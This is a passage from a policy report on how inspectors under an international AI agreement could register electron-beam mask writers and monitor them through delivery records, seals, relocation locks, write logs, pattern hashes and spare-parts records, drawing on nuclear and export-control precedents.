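Mask writers are easier to register than scanners in one respect, because there are fewer of them. ASML alone shipped 179 EUV and immersion scanners in 2025, while keeping the mask writer fleet at a stable size takes only about 11 to 27 new machines a year. But a mask writer, unlike a scanner, can be outside the fab that depends on it, so finding a hidden fab would not necessarily lead inspectors to the machine that made its masks.

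## How a register would be built and checked for missing machines

Inspectors could build a register of mask writers by comparing the makers' delivery records with what owners declare. The comparison would show which machines were delivered but never declared, any of which could supply a hidden fab with masks. Several published proposals for AI agreements cover chip-making equipment, but none of their equipment lists names mask writers. The register described here is therefore an illustration combining parts of those proposals with methods from nuclear inspection.

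### What published proposals would track

Baker's sketch has the widest scope. States would declare their AI chips and the machines that make them. Inspectors would look for undeclared machines at declared fabs, check the buildings for secret rooms, monitor what the fabs buy and supervise the destruction of old machines. Baker leaves open which types of equipment to include.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest counting a fab's lithography machines to work out the maximum number of chips it could produce. If inspectors found an EUV scanner, they would also know roughly which chips the fab could make. This method works for machines inside a fab, but a mask writer may be in another country. Wasil and colleagues also propose searching customs data for unusual imports. They cite as a precedent Blue Lantern, an American programme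 that checks arms exports before the government grants a licence and again after delivery. The check after delivery would fill a gap in ordinary export licences, which describe only a planned sale.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that key companies in the chip supply chain register their production facilities and document each transfer of components, creating a chain of custody. Intelligence agencies and an international body would track supplies from raw materials to EUV machines, and fab inspections would include inventory audits. Scher and Thiergart think fab inspections could be ready within a year, but they estimate one to three years for tracking materials and parts and leave the details to future work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends restricting critical equipment,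 such as EUV machines.

The most detailed legal text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require approval for every sale or transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even within one country. The United States and China, the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, would both have to agree. The treaty would normally ban sales to countries outside it.

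It is unclear whether this rule would cover mask writers. The draft defines the equipment as whatever people use to "fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips", and gives lithography, deposition, etching and measuring tools as examples. A mask writer makes masks, not chips, so a government could argue that it falls outside the definition. Another government could reply that mask writing is a kind of lithography. This matters because members could freely trade with each other in equipment for making other advanced chips, and the same mask writer can make masks for those chips and for AI chips. The draft leaves the full equipment list to an annex, which could settle the question by naming mask writers.

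*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest proposal to a register of mask writers. It proposes that an international body keep a secure register of critical chip-making items, backed by compulsory declarations, tamper-resistant transfer records and audits. The suggested list includes EUV scanners, inspection tools, and EUV masks and blanks, but not the machines that write the masks. The list is open-ended, so the body could add them.

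Equipment gets little attention in this literature. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that only two included export controls on fab equipment: the draft treaty and the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues. They think a fab that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to hide today, and probably will be for some years. They expect hidden data centres to become a problem for inspectors before hidden fabs do, but agree that tracking equipment would help later.

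If they are right, governments can delay paying for a full inspection system, but governments should collect the delivery records now. Owners sell and scrap machines every year, and each undocumented sale or scrapping makes the history harder to reconstruct.

### What each entry would contain

The draft treaty has no register of equipment, but its register of AI chips is a useful model. Members would have 120 days to list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of their chips, and would update the list at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. An equivalent entry for a mask writer might look like this:

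| Item | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The maker's number and the register's own | Match the machine to its delivery record and avoid counting it twice |
| Model | Original model and later upgrades | Show which masks it can write |
| Owner | Owner, and operator if different | Show who must answer for it |
| Site | Address, building and room | Let an inspector find it |
| Status | Running, idle, stored, under repair or awaiting scrapping | Include machines that write no masks |
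| Major components | Serial numbers of the column, stage and blanking array | Detect parts from another machine |
| Changes of hands | Dates, sellers, buyers and dealers | Keep an unbroken history |
| Proof of scrapping | Certificate, photographs and what happened to the main parts | Stop an owner from writing off a working machine |

Serial numbers need to be recorded carefully because one writer can contain hardware from two makers. An IMS machine with a JEOL stage should have one entry under IMS that lists the stage as a component. If a dealer rebuilds a machine from two old ones, its entry should refer to both.

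Scrapping is the easiest event to fake. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell its parts without permission. The same rule would suit mask writers, except that a blanket ban on salvage would hurt mask shops, which rely on retired machines for scarce spares. The register could instead let owners keep parts as long as the hardest ones to replace, such as a blanking array, get their own entries.

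As a cheaper alternative, Baker mentions storing AI chips and chip-making machines until they are obsolete and then destroying them. This would work poorly for mask writers, because they may still make useful masks after 15 years, while a chip loses much of its value within a few.

### Starting with the makers

The inspectorate that verifies the agreement would first ask NuFlare, JEOL and IMS for a list of every electron-beam mask writer they have delivered. Each maker installs its machines and tests them with the buyer, so it should know at least the serial number, customer, address and date. Service records would show where the machine was at the last visit. No maker has published such a list, and it is not publicly known how complete the older records are.

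A small team could trace every machine on the register one by one. Sustaining the estimated fleet would take 11 to 27 new machines a year. If the three makers had delivered at that rate since 2000, the register would have roughly 300 to 700 entries.

Makers would reasonably object that their customer lists are commercial secrets, since a competitor could infer from a delivery date when a chipmaker plans to start a new process. But they probably already share much of this information with their own governments when they apply for export licences. The new risk is that a rival government would see it. The inspectorate could limit that risk by keeping the register confidential and publishing only totals.

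Countries have shared more sensitive information than this for arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union listed the locations of their strategic weapons in a classified side agreement to the 1991 START treaty, as Scher and colleagues describe. But private companies reporting to a mask writer register would be disclosing their customers' secrets rather than their own, so the register would probably need national laws that override confidentiality clauses in sales contracts.

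A harder problem arises if a maker's home country stays outside the agreement. The draft treaty starts with the United States and China, neither of which is home to any of the three makers. Washington might get IMS's records through Intel, its majority owner, but without Japan the register would lack NuFlare's and JEOL's records. Member countries could still collect purchase contracts and import records from their own mask shops. These would identify many of the machines in member countries but would not show how many NuFlare had shipped elsewhere.

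Japan might not have to join as a full member. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Japan and Austria could make a similar arrangement limited to delivery records, which would be a smaller commitment than accepting restrictions on their own AI industries.

### Owners' declarations and site visits

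Owners would separately declare every writer they have, including spares and machines in storage. The inspectorate should collect these declarations before owners can see the makers' lists. Otherwise, an owner could see which machines the maker forgot to list and leave them out too.

A grace period would improve the first declarations. Some owners may have bought used machines without proper paperwork or exported them without a licence. If they could report these machines within the first 120 days without punishment, they would have less reason to hide them. After that, inspectors could concentrate on the machines still missing.

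Inspectors would then visit the sites, read the serial numbers on each machine's frame and main components, and photograph the machine. They would also check that it is a complete writer, since an empty cabinet with the right number plate would otherwise pass. Reading the number on a blanking array might require opening the machine, so inspectors could do that during scheduled maintenance.

The visits would take little labour. If 300 writers were spread over 100 sites, and two inspectors spent three days at each, one full round would take 600 working days. Three full-time inspectors could finish it in a year, not counting travel and reports. The number of sites and the length of the visits are assumptions. Baker, citing an IAEA publication, says a stocktaking at a large nuclear facility takes up to ten inspectors one to two weeks. Nuclear material is also harder to count, because it can be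 powder, pellets or scrap, whereas a mask writer is a single machine.

Some mask writers were made by companies that no longer exist. Applied Materials may still have some of Etec's records, but other records may have disappeared with the companies that kept them. To cover these machines, the register would need to require anyone who possesses a mask writer to declare it, regardless of who made it. The inspectorate would give each of these machines a new number, attach a plate and record its history as far as the owner could document it from sources such as old accounts, insurance policies and import papers.

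After the grace period, possessing an undeclared writer would be a violation even if nobody could say where it came from. The inspectorate should count writers that lack delivery records separately, because it cannot calculate how many of them are missing. Most would be too old to make advanced masks, which limits the harm from failing to find some of them.

### Finding the missing machines

With both lists in hand, the inspectorate can look for gaps:

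**unexplained machines = delivered − declared − proven scrapped**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the makers report 400 deliveries, owners declare 300 machines, and certificates prove that 70 were scrapped. That leaves 30 machines unexplained.

The inspectorate has to match individual serial numbers, because totals alone can hide missing machines. Suppose five of the 300 declared machines appear in no delivery record, perhaps because a smaller company built them. Then only 295 of the 400 delivered machines have a matching declaration, and 35 machines are actually unexplained.

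The 30 unexplained machines matter more than mistakes among the declared ones. A declared entry might give the wrong room, an outdated model or a former owner, but it also gives inspectors an address to check. At worst, the machine is really somewhere else, and a visit would expose the false entry. Nobody knows where to look for the unexplained machines. A hidden fab might need only one mask set, and at the earlier estimate of ten sets a year per machine, these 30 could write 300 a year.

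Most of the 30 would probably have innocent explanations. An owner may have scrapped a machine years ago, when there was no reason to keep proof, or a dealer may have resold it under a different number. Investigators could ask the maker when it last serviced the machine or sold parts for it, then question the last known owner.

However, solving the innocent cases does little to rule out a hidden machine. If each of the 30 machines has an independent 2% chance of being hidden and in working order, the chance that at least one is hidden is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If investigators can clear an innocent machine 87% of the time but can never clear a hidden one, clearing 26 machines lowers that chance only to about 44%. The investigation is still worthwhile because it leaves four machines to pursue instead of 30.

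### Can rivals trust the makers' records?

The comparison works only if the two lists are independent. If a maker and an owner agree to leave the same machine off both lists, the illustrative totals become 399 delivered and 299 declared. The number of unexplained machines is still 30, so the comparison does not reveal the omission.

China would have particular reason to worry that a machine delivered to a secret American project might never appear in the records. Two of the three makers are in Japan, an American ally, and an American chipmaker owns most of the third. Chinese mask shops might fear that the United States would use their declarations to decide which machines to cut off from service. The United States would also have doubts about declarations from Chinese owners.

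Other companies' records could make such collusion harder. JEOL, for instance, has supplied stages for IMS's writers. If IMS reported 100 machines of a certain type and JEOL reported 104 stages for them, inspectors could ask whether the other four were spares or were in machines missing from the list. Inspectors could also check export licences, customs entries, bank payments and the makers' audited accounts, all of which conspirators would have to falsify consistently.

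Serial numbers could provide another check. If a maker numbers its machines consecutively from 1, inspectors can estimate the total from a random sample:

**estimated total = highest number seen × (1 + 1 ÷ machines seen) − 1**

Statisticians used this method in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from serial numbers. If inspectors saw 40 machines and the highest serial number was 117, they would estimate that the maker had built about 119. A delivery list with only 105 machines would need explaining. The method fails if the maker skips numbers or gives secret machines a separate series. It also assumes a random sample, which the machines in one country are not. Even so, a Chinese inspector could make this check using machines in China, without relying on a Japanese archive.

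The draft treaty also allows the United States and China to verify compliance independently. If each received a copy of the records, neither would have to trust the other's comparison, but two rival governments would then have more commercial information.

### Why sampling is not enough

Inspectors often check a random sample rather than every entry. If 10 of the 300 declared entries are false and inspectors visit 60 machines, the chance that the first visit misses a false entry is 290/300. The chance that the second also misses is 289/299, and so on. Multiplying all 60 fractions gives about 0.10, so inspectors would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one false entry.

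Baker gives a simpler formula for a single round of inspections, which treats every visit as a fresh draw from the whole list:

**visits needed = log(1 − desired probability) ÷ log(1 − false entries ÷ declared machines)**

This gives 68 visits for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 10 false entries. The exact figure is lower, at 61, because inspectors don't visit the same machine twice.

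Baker applies the formula to AI chips, where a serious violation would take at least 10,000 chips. Even with 2.5 billion chips in the world, checking about 580,000 a year would give a 90% chance of detecting such a violation. With mask writers, a single machine may be enough for a violation. The table shows how quickly a sample becomes less useful as the number of false entries falls.

| False entries among 300 | Chance of finding at least one in 60 visits | Visits needed for a 90% chance |
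|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 61 |
| 3 | 49% | 161 |
| 1 | 20% | 270 |

The inspectorate should therefore visit every declared machine in the first round. Sampling would be more useful for surprise checks afterwards, when an owner might have moved a machine that inspectors had already seen.

Inspectors cannot find an undeclared machine by visiting declared ones, because they choose their sample from the 300 entries on the list. Even if they visited all 300 and found every entry correct, they would learn nothing about the 30 machines missing from the list.

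### Nuclear declarations and the case of Syria

Nuclear inspectors likewise check that a state's declaration is correct and that nothing is missing from it. Under the standard IAEA agreements, a state declares all the nuclear material on its territory and where it is, and inspectors verify the amounts. Baker found no evidence that any state had tried to divert enough material for a weapon from a facility under these agreements. South Korea and Yugoslavia reportedly diverted tiny amounts. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned larger diversions but never carried them out.

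Checking for omissions went much worse, as the undeclared sites in Iraq showed. One possible reason is that good inspections at declared sites gave governments an incentive to cheat elsewhere. Inspecting every registered mask writer could likewise lead a state that wanted secret masks to prefer a machine that had never been registered.

After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that most states have since accepted. It requires states to report exports of certain nuclear equipment and where the buyer intends to use it. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the report. A register of mask writers could work the same way. Japan would report that NuFlare had shipped a machine, and the buyer's government would confirm that it had arrived.

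The investigation of Syria shows how trade records can expose a false explanation. Israel bombed a building there in 2007, and Western intelligence agencies later told the IAEA that it had contained an undeclared nuclear reactor. During the investigation, Syria said that a suspect material was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals. According to the shipping documents, it was for filtering acid. Inspectors could then ask about this specific contradiction, although it did not prove what the material was for.

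The case also shows the limits of documents. The first lead came from intelligence agencies, which shared it after the reactor had been destroyed. Syria then did not answer some of the IAEA's requests for information. The IAEA could have demanded a special inspection, but it has rarely used that power because the political threshold is so high.

The register's rules would therefore need to specify in advance what happens when a machine is missing. Al Ramiah and colleagues would treat mismatched inventories as violations, with penalties that include losing access to controlled components. That would be too harsh at the start, when most mismatches would come from poor records, and it could discourage honest owners from reporting gaps. After the grace period, the inspectorate could give the last known owner a fixed time to produce the machine or prove what happened to it. An owner who could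 do neither would have to let inspectors into any site where the machine might be, and could lose the right to buy new writers or parts until the case was closed.

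## Monitoring registered writers through location, logs and service

A registered mask writer can still supply a hidden fab. Its owner could move it to a secret site, or keep it in place and write undeclared masks between ordinary orders. Inspectors could watch for both using instruments on the machine and its service company's records. Most of the scheme below is illustrative, but locks that stop a machine from running after it is moved already exist. Japanese machine-tool makers have fitted them for almost twenty years.

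### Has the machine moved?

Moving a mask writer is slow. Engineers have to open the vacuum, separate the column from its pumps and electronics, and rebuild everything in another clean room with very little vibration. Then they have to align the beam and recalibrate the machine from the beginning. Guanshi's shop in Ningbo took about three months to go from delivery of its first electron-beam writer to trial production, and a move would probably take about as long.

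This delay helps inspectors. If reinstallation takes three months and a mask set five weeks, a writer that leaves its registered site needs about 18 weeks to produce a set somewhere else. Inspectors who visited every writer three times a year, or about every 17 weeks, would discover that it was missing before then, though not where it had gone. At the earlier estimate of 600 working days for a round of 300 writers, three rounds a year would take nine inspectors.

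Instruments could reveal sooner that a writer had been moved. Inspectors could thread a seal, a numbered tag or loop that nobody can open without visibly damaging it, through the bolts that hold the column to its base. Nuclear inspectors use seals together with cameras. A camera facing the writer would show that it was still there, and a networked motion sensor could report a move within minutes. Each of these can also give a false alarm. Repairs break seals, power cuts stop cameras, and an earthquake could set off motion sensors across Taiwan. The inspectorate would need a routine for these cases, such as a photograph and a new seal after each repair.

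ASML monitors its EUV scanners closely, but in 2026 its records did not convince the American government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company's leaders he was concerned that one of these machines might have reached China. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip*, ASML responded with a document listing 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. The company also said that it automatically detects any loss of connection and that customers cannot relocate a machine without its help. Senior officials replied that ASML had shipped China special equipment for transporting EUV machines, as well as components. ASML denied this, and the officials declined to show their evidence.

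Location data could not have settled the whole dispute, because a sensor on a complete machine cannot track loose parts. But the Americans were also being asked to trust a company with a large business in China. With mask writers, the inspectorate could hold the location data itself and let a government with doubts send someone to inspect any registered machine.

### Japan's relocation locks

Machine tools are computer-controlled lathes and mills that shape metal, and the most precise ones can make parts for missiles or uranium centrifuges. A 2010 notice from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) sets requirements for relocation detectors on these machines. The maker must guarantee that the device will detect a move to another factory, another building on the same site or another floor of the same building. After a move, the machine must not run until someone enters a password.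 The maker keeps the password and may release it only with the consent of the exporter, who has promised to check first that the user is keeping the pledges made at purchase.

METI promotes these devices partly by reducing paperwork. Under the 2010 notice, an owner whose machine has a detector can move the machine within the same country without asking for consent, as long as its ownership and the right to use it stay the same. In 2025 METI extended bulk licences, which cover many shipments at once, to machine tools with detectors for some destinations. In March 2014 it also began requiring detectors on controlled machine tools sent to dealers' stock in many countries, according to a 2015 request from the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), an industry body that wanted seven countries exempted.

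At least two machine-tool makers fit relocation detectors to every new machine. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* reports that Mazak's detectors require a new pass code after each move, which only the company can issue. DMG MORI's *Export Control* describes a stricter procedure, in which export-control staff register the GPS position of the planned site and the name of the employee who will go there. The employee then takes a GPS reading at the site, and the machine stays locked unless the reading matches the registered position. Other detectors need no satellite signal. *Relocation detection method and relocation detection unit* (Ono, 2014), a DMG MORI patent, describes one that integrates the readings from an acceleration sensor. Integrating twice gives the distance travelled, which in principle distinguishes a real move from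 a jolt.

The lock comes with obligations for the owner. *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), a guide from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA), tells owners to consult the supplier before they scrap a machine, merge with another company, close down or evacuate a machine from a disaster area. Buyers also sign pledges that stay in force until the machine is used up or scrapped. According to JMTBA, an owner who breaks a pledge may be refused new Japanese machines and may lose service on its other machines too.

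These measures have not prevented diversion. In a 2021 request to METI, JMTBA and CISTEC conceded that machine tools accounted for most breaches of end-user pledges. They argued that a locked machine poses no security risk, and offered to prove each case with three photographs, one each of the whole machine, the lock's display and the serial number. In 2025, a METI investigation found that more than 300 precision machine tools made by Tsugami had gone missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies. About 30 had turned up in Russia, according to Kyiv Independent's *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms*. Nobody could disable the machines remotely, so METI told Tsugami to stop supporting them. It is unclear from the article whether the machines had relocation detectors.

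Tsugami has more than 100,000 lathes in China, according to *“Lost” Machines* (2025) by the Ukrainian research group StateWatch, so the missing lathes are about 0.3% of them. The same loss rate among 300 mask writers would mean about one missing machine, which could be enough for a hidden fab.

Much of the Japanese practice would suit mask writers, and some of it would work better on them than on machine tools. CISTEC complained that detectors made small lathes too expensive to compete, but the cost would hardly matter on a machine priced at 50 million euros. It also complained that makers without a local service network had to send staff from Japan to enter passwords, but a mask writer already needs its maker's engineers after a move.

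The device's position check would also need changing, because GPS signals are weak inside large buildings. An inspector could, for example, take a signed position reading outside and carry it into the clean room. The device should raise an alarm first and lock the writer only at the next loading, because a mistaken lock halfway through a ten-hour exposure would ruin the mask. A state that had learned to run a writer without its maker could probably also remove the lock within a few months.

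The password would also be a political problem, because if only a Japanese company could issue it, a Chinese mask shop would see it as a way to shut the shop down in a dispute. The inspectorate could hold a second copy under rules that require it to release the password once an inspector has confirmed the new site. If that were still unacceptable, an alarm without a lock would keep most of the benefit, because inspectors mainly need to know that the machine has moved.

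An owner who wants secret masks has little reason to move the writer, because it is easier to write the masks where the machine stands and carry them out. A full set of 70 six-inch plates would fit in a car.

### What has the machine written?

A write log is the machine's record of each exposure. A useful entry would give the plate's serial number, the start and finish times, the dose, the area written and an identifier for the pattern file. Mask shops need most of this information to trace defects. But the owner controls the log and could delete an entry, so inspectors would want evidence from outside the owner's computers. A sealed recorder could measure when the beam is on, and a camera over the loading door could count plates. A writer that makes 700 masks a year loads about two plates a day, so counting them automatically is easy.

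The recorder works best on a multi-beam writer, because every mask of a given type takes about the same time. Suppose the beam runs for 500 hours in a month and each mask takes ten hours. If the log lists 43 masks, 70 hours are unexplained, which is enough time to write seven more. On a shaped-beam writer, a few unusually complex patterns could account for the same 70 hours, so inspectors would also need the number of shots in each job.

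Plates provide a second count:

**unexplained plates = blanks received − masks shipped − plates scrapped − plates still on site**

In an invented example, a shop that received 7,500 blanks in a year, shipped 6,500 masks, scrapped 450 plates and had 480 blanks left would be missing 70. The count has to include the shop's laser writers, since they may use the same stock of blanks.

The obvious way to hide undeclared masks is to report them as scrap. If 6% of masks fail, a shop that writes 7,000 a year scraps about 420. Reporting another 70 good masks as failures would raise the rate to only 7%. The shop should therefore keep its failed plates until an inspector has checked their serial numbers and watched someone break them.

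Totals are even less useful for detecting a hidden mask set from its writing time. A 70-mask set takes 700 hours, a tenth of one writer's productive year, and the owner could attribute the missing time to a month-long breakdown. In a shop with ten writers, 700 hours is only a hundredth of the productive time. If the machines were available for 79% of the year instead of 80%, the shop would lose 876 hours, more than the whole set requires. If a laser could write 45 of the masks, the electron-beam writers would need only 250 hours for the other 25.

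Inspectors therefore need a record of every mask, linked to the customer who received it. An owner who wants to hide a mask then has to explain it falsely, and inspectors can check each false explanation against evidence the owner does not control.

| How an owner might hide a mask | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|
| Delete the log entry | Beam hours and the camera's plate count exceed the log |
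| Record it as a failed plate | The plate is missing from the scrap |
| Record it as a test plate | The plate is missing, or carries a chip pattern |
| Record it under a real customer's name | The customer's fab has no such mask |
| Write a different pattern under a real order | The pattern in the log differs from the customer's file |
| Write an extra copy of a real mask | The log lists two copies and the fab has one |

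Random sampling works much better for finding hidden mask sets than for finding missing machines, because a mask set leaves many false records instead of one. If 70 of a ten-writer shop's 7,000 yearly records are false, checking about 225 at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one. For a one-writer shop with 70 false records among 700, 22 checks give the same chance. If the owner of the larger shop hides just the 25 critical masks, the number rises to about 615. These figures are minimums because they assume that every check of a false record exposes it.

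Confirming deliveries with the customer is the weakest check, because a fab owned by the same company or government as the mask shop could falsely confirm receiving masks that went elsewhere. Inspectors would have to see at least a sample of the masks at the fab.

### Checking masks without seeing the designs

Each mask holds the pattern for one layer of a chip, and a full set reveals much of the design. No chipmaker would let foreign inspectors copy its pattern files, so the log has to identify each pattern without disclosing it.

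A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, in this case the pattern to be written. Changing even one shape in the pattern produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the pattern. The sealed recorder would calculate a hash of the data as it entered the writer and store it with the plate's serial number. The inspectorate would keep only the hashes.

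For each mask in the random sample, the customer would open the original file on a computer inside the mask shop, and the inspector would watch the computer compute the same hash from it. The file would never leave the building. The inspector could also count identical hashes to learn how many copies of each mask the shop had written. Spare copies are normal, especially of EUV masks, but each one would have to be accounted for.

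Checking hashes has two problems. The customer's file and the data entering the writer are in different formats, so comparing them requires repeating the conversion with the same software and settings. More seriously, a matching hash proves only that the shop wrote the file it declared. A company could declare a secret AI processor as a chip for network equipment, and every hash would match.

To catch a false description, inspectors would have to learn something about the pattern, though a coarse picture might be enough. Large AI processors often fill most of the area that a scanner can expose at once, whereas a mask for small chips carries many copies side by side. An inspector could see this difference without making out individual transistors, but a big network chip could look similar to a big AI chip. Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads, where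 inspectors must confirm that a warhead is real without learning how it works. Their usual solution is a jointly built instrument that takes a detailed measurement but displays only a pass or a fail, though nobody is known to have built one for photomasks.

Installing recorders on older writers could be difficult too, because each model has its own data path and some of the manufacturers no longer exist. Inspectors could instead monitor those machines using the camera, the plate count and the shop's own hashes. This evidence would be weaker, but inspectors could compensate by checking more masks.

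### What spare parts reveal

Parts offer a check that doesn't depend on the mask shop's own records. A replacement blanking array for a registered writer would leave the following trail:

1. The owner reports a fault, or the maker predicts one from the array's age, and the order names the writer's serial number.
2. The maker ships an array with its own serial number, under an export licence if it crosses a border.
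3. An engineer installs it, notes the serial numbers of both arrays and the hours on the machine, and calibrates the beam.
4. The old array goes back to the maker, who can compare its wear with the hours in the write log.
5. The inspectorate updates the register entry.

The owner of a hidden mask writer would have to order parts in the name of a registered machine or find them elsewhere, so the service records would be inaccurate or incomplete.

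| Mismatch | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An old part never comes back | It is in an unregistered writer or a spare stock | Staff threw it away |
| A part "fails" after little use | The owner wants a second one | Manufacturing defect |
| A returned part shows more wear than the log implies | The writer made masks that are not in the log | The part was faulty |
| A writer runs far beyond a part's normal life without a replacement | The owner has a secret stock or another supplier | The part lasted unusually long |
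| An engineer visits an address that is not on the register | There is an unregistered writer | The visit was for another product |
| A maker's local subsidiary receives more parts than it installs | Parts are leaking through the subsidiary | It is building up stock |

C4ADS (2024), an American research group, found that Russian subsidiaries of foreign machine-tool firms still obtained their parent companies' products after the parents had supposedly left Russia. Brokers in third countries also supplied Russian buyers with used machines. A parts register for mask writers should therefore record which machine each part goes into, not just which of the maker's branch offices received it.

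The total number of arrays a shop uses would reveal very little about hidden writers. If arrays last 2.5 years on average, a shop with ten multi-beam writers uses about 20 in five years, and chance would make that number vary by four or five. A hidden writer in full-time use would add only two. But if the maker supplied a new array only in exchange for the old one, even a single missing array would be noticeable. Owners could still keep spares if they declared them and inspectors could see them.

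The signal could take years to appear. The earlier endurance formula, adjusted for part-time use, becomes:

**years until a new part is needed = (1 + spares) × lifetime in full use ÷ share of the time in use**

The table assumes that an electron source lasts one year and an array lasts 2.5 years, which is IMS's average. "Light use" means writing two mask sets a year, which takes about 20% of the writer's time. The light-use figures also assume that parts wear only while the beam is on.

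| Hidden writer | First new source needed | First new array needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time use, no spares | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| Full-time use, three spares of each | 4 years | 10 years |
| Light use, no spares | 5 years | 12.5 years |
| Light use, three spares of each | 20 years | 50 years |

In the third case, the fab would have ten mask sets before it needed its first source. The time in the last row is probably longer than the machine would last. Unexpected faults could produce the signal sooner. At the earlier illustrative rate of one fault every six months that only the maker can repair, a writer in full-time use has an 86% chance of needing the maker's help within a year. The owner would then have to abandon the machine, strip another one for parts, or place an order that doesn't match any registered writer's condition.

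Parts records are therefore better at exposing a programme that writes masks year after year than one that needs a single set. They also work only if inspectors know how many spares owners already had when the agreement began, so inspectors must ask the makers for records of past parts sales as well as machine deliveries.

### Makers as sources of evidence

A manufacturer's service engineers see more than an inspector would during an occasional visit, because they read the machine's fault history, know what normal wear looks like, and notice when someone has opened a cover. PurePC's *Chińscy inżynierowie rzekomo uszkodzili maszynę litograficzną ASML DUV podczas próby inżynierii wstecznej*, citing The National Interest, reports that Chinese engineers broke an older DUV scanner while trying to copy it and then called ASML to repair it. The visiting technicians reportedly saw at once that someone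 had taken it apart. ASML has not confirmed the account.

Engineers also see things they have promised to keep secret, such as job names, production volumes and the equipment nearby. If customers expected engineers to report everything, customers would call them less often or cover up more of the room. A short, fixed list of reportable facts would give them less reason to do either. It could contain the writer's serial number and address, its operating hours, the parts fitted and removed, and any broken seals. Buyers could agree to this list in the purchase contract, much as buyers of Japanese machine tools already sign pledges that last for the life of the machine.

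Makers have a commercial motive to find unregistered machines, but a weaker one to report good customers who misuse registered ones. A maker earns nothing from a writer that someone else repairs with grey-market parts, and an unrecorded second-hand sale may replace the sale of a new machine. However, a maker that reported a large customer could lose service income and future sales. ASML earned €5.62 billion from maintaining and upgrading installed machines in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times.

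Governments also doubt the makers' honesty. In the dispute over EUV scanners, senior American officials said that ASML was not acting in good faith and was putting short-term profit before national security. ASML called this false. Chinese officials would have similar doubts about NuFlare or IMS if those companies reported only to Tokyo, Vienna or Washington. Makers should therefore report to the inspectorate, which could compare their reports with seals, logs and returned parts.

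A state's willingness to admit the engineers depends on whether it has joined the agreement. China recently introduced rules that let it penalise foreign companies for complying with American sanctions or export controls, according to Hindustan Times' *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*. Under these rules, a maker that passed on information to help a foreign government cut off a Chinese fab could be punished, and its staff in China would be at risk. If China had signed the agreement, it could legally require the maker to pass on the same information. It could still insist that a Chinese official accompany each engineer, but this would hardly interfere with checking serial numbers.

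Individual engineers might also learn of a machine that their employer would prefer to ignore. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on whistleblowers, among other sources, to help locate AI chips. A field engineer asked to repair a writer at an unlisted address could report it in the same way, as long as the engineer could leave the country before the report had consequences.

### Denying service or learning from it

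If a government bans the makers' engineers from servicing a writer, it loses the evidence they would gather, including serial numbers, wear data and returned parts. The ban also gives the owner a reason to stockpile spares, copy parts and set up independent repair teams, all of which monitoring is supposed to detect.

Lithos Graphein uses a related argument to warn that a ban would pass ASML's scanners to Shanghai Aishengna. The newsletter ChinaTalk, which published Graphein's *Lithography*, credits the author with decades of experience in the industry. According to Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg*, a German summary of the argument, the machines' operating data may be especially valuable. A newcomer that has built a prototype still needs years of experience with machines in continuous production. Local companies that took over the maintenance would get that experience from ASML's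 own machines. Chinese fabs already have trained staff, repair procedures and spare parts, so production would not stop at once.

Supporters of a ban can reply that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, by IO+'s unsourced estimate, while a new scanner maker would need much longer to catch up. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft wants to withhold parts and maintenance only from machines at advanced fabs, so ASML's engineers would still work at China's other fabs. Graphein's own account also includes evidence that copying is hard. Nikon's immersion scanners can compete with ASML's when used alone, but fabs struggle to use both on one production line because the two makers' layers don't line up well enough. A company that copied the parts would still have this problem.

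The reply is fairly strong for scanners if the aim is to reduce China's output in the next few years, and weaker if the aim is to keep China dependent for a decade. Hardwareluxx leaves open which effect would be larger, and no public data settles the question.

Denying service is less effective against mask writers than against scanners. A scanner has to keep running for as long as the fab makes chips, so declining performance reduces output month by month. A hidden fab needs its mask writer for only about five weeks per design. Even if the writer's accuracy started to fall 12 months after the last service visit, the owner could have written ten mask sets by then. A service ban would hurt ordinary Chinese mask shops, which write thousands of masks a year, much more than it would hurt a secret programme.

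Continued service is therefore the better choice for writers in countries that accept monitoring, if the makers exchange parts one for one and keep declared spares to a minimum. Small stocks would expose a hidden writer sooner and shorten the time an owner could keep running a writer after a later cut-off. An owner with one spare source could run a writer full-time for two years after a ban, compared with four years for an owner with three. If a country refused monitoring, ending service would not lose any records, so the makers' governments could stop the supply of parts. These governments would need to act together, because Japan and the Netherlands have so far resisted American pressure to ban repairs of restricted equipment already in China.

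## Masks made without a registered writer

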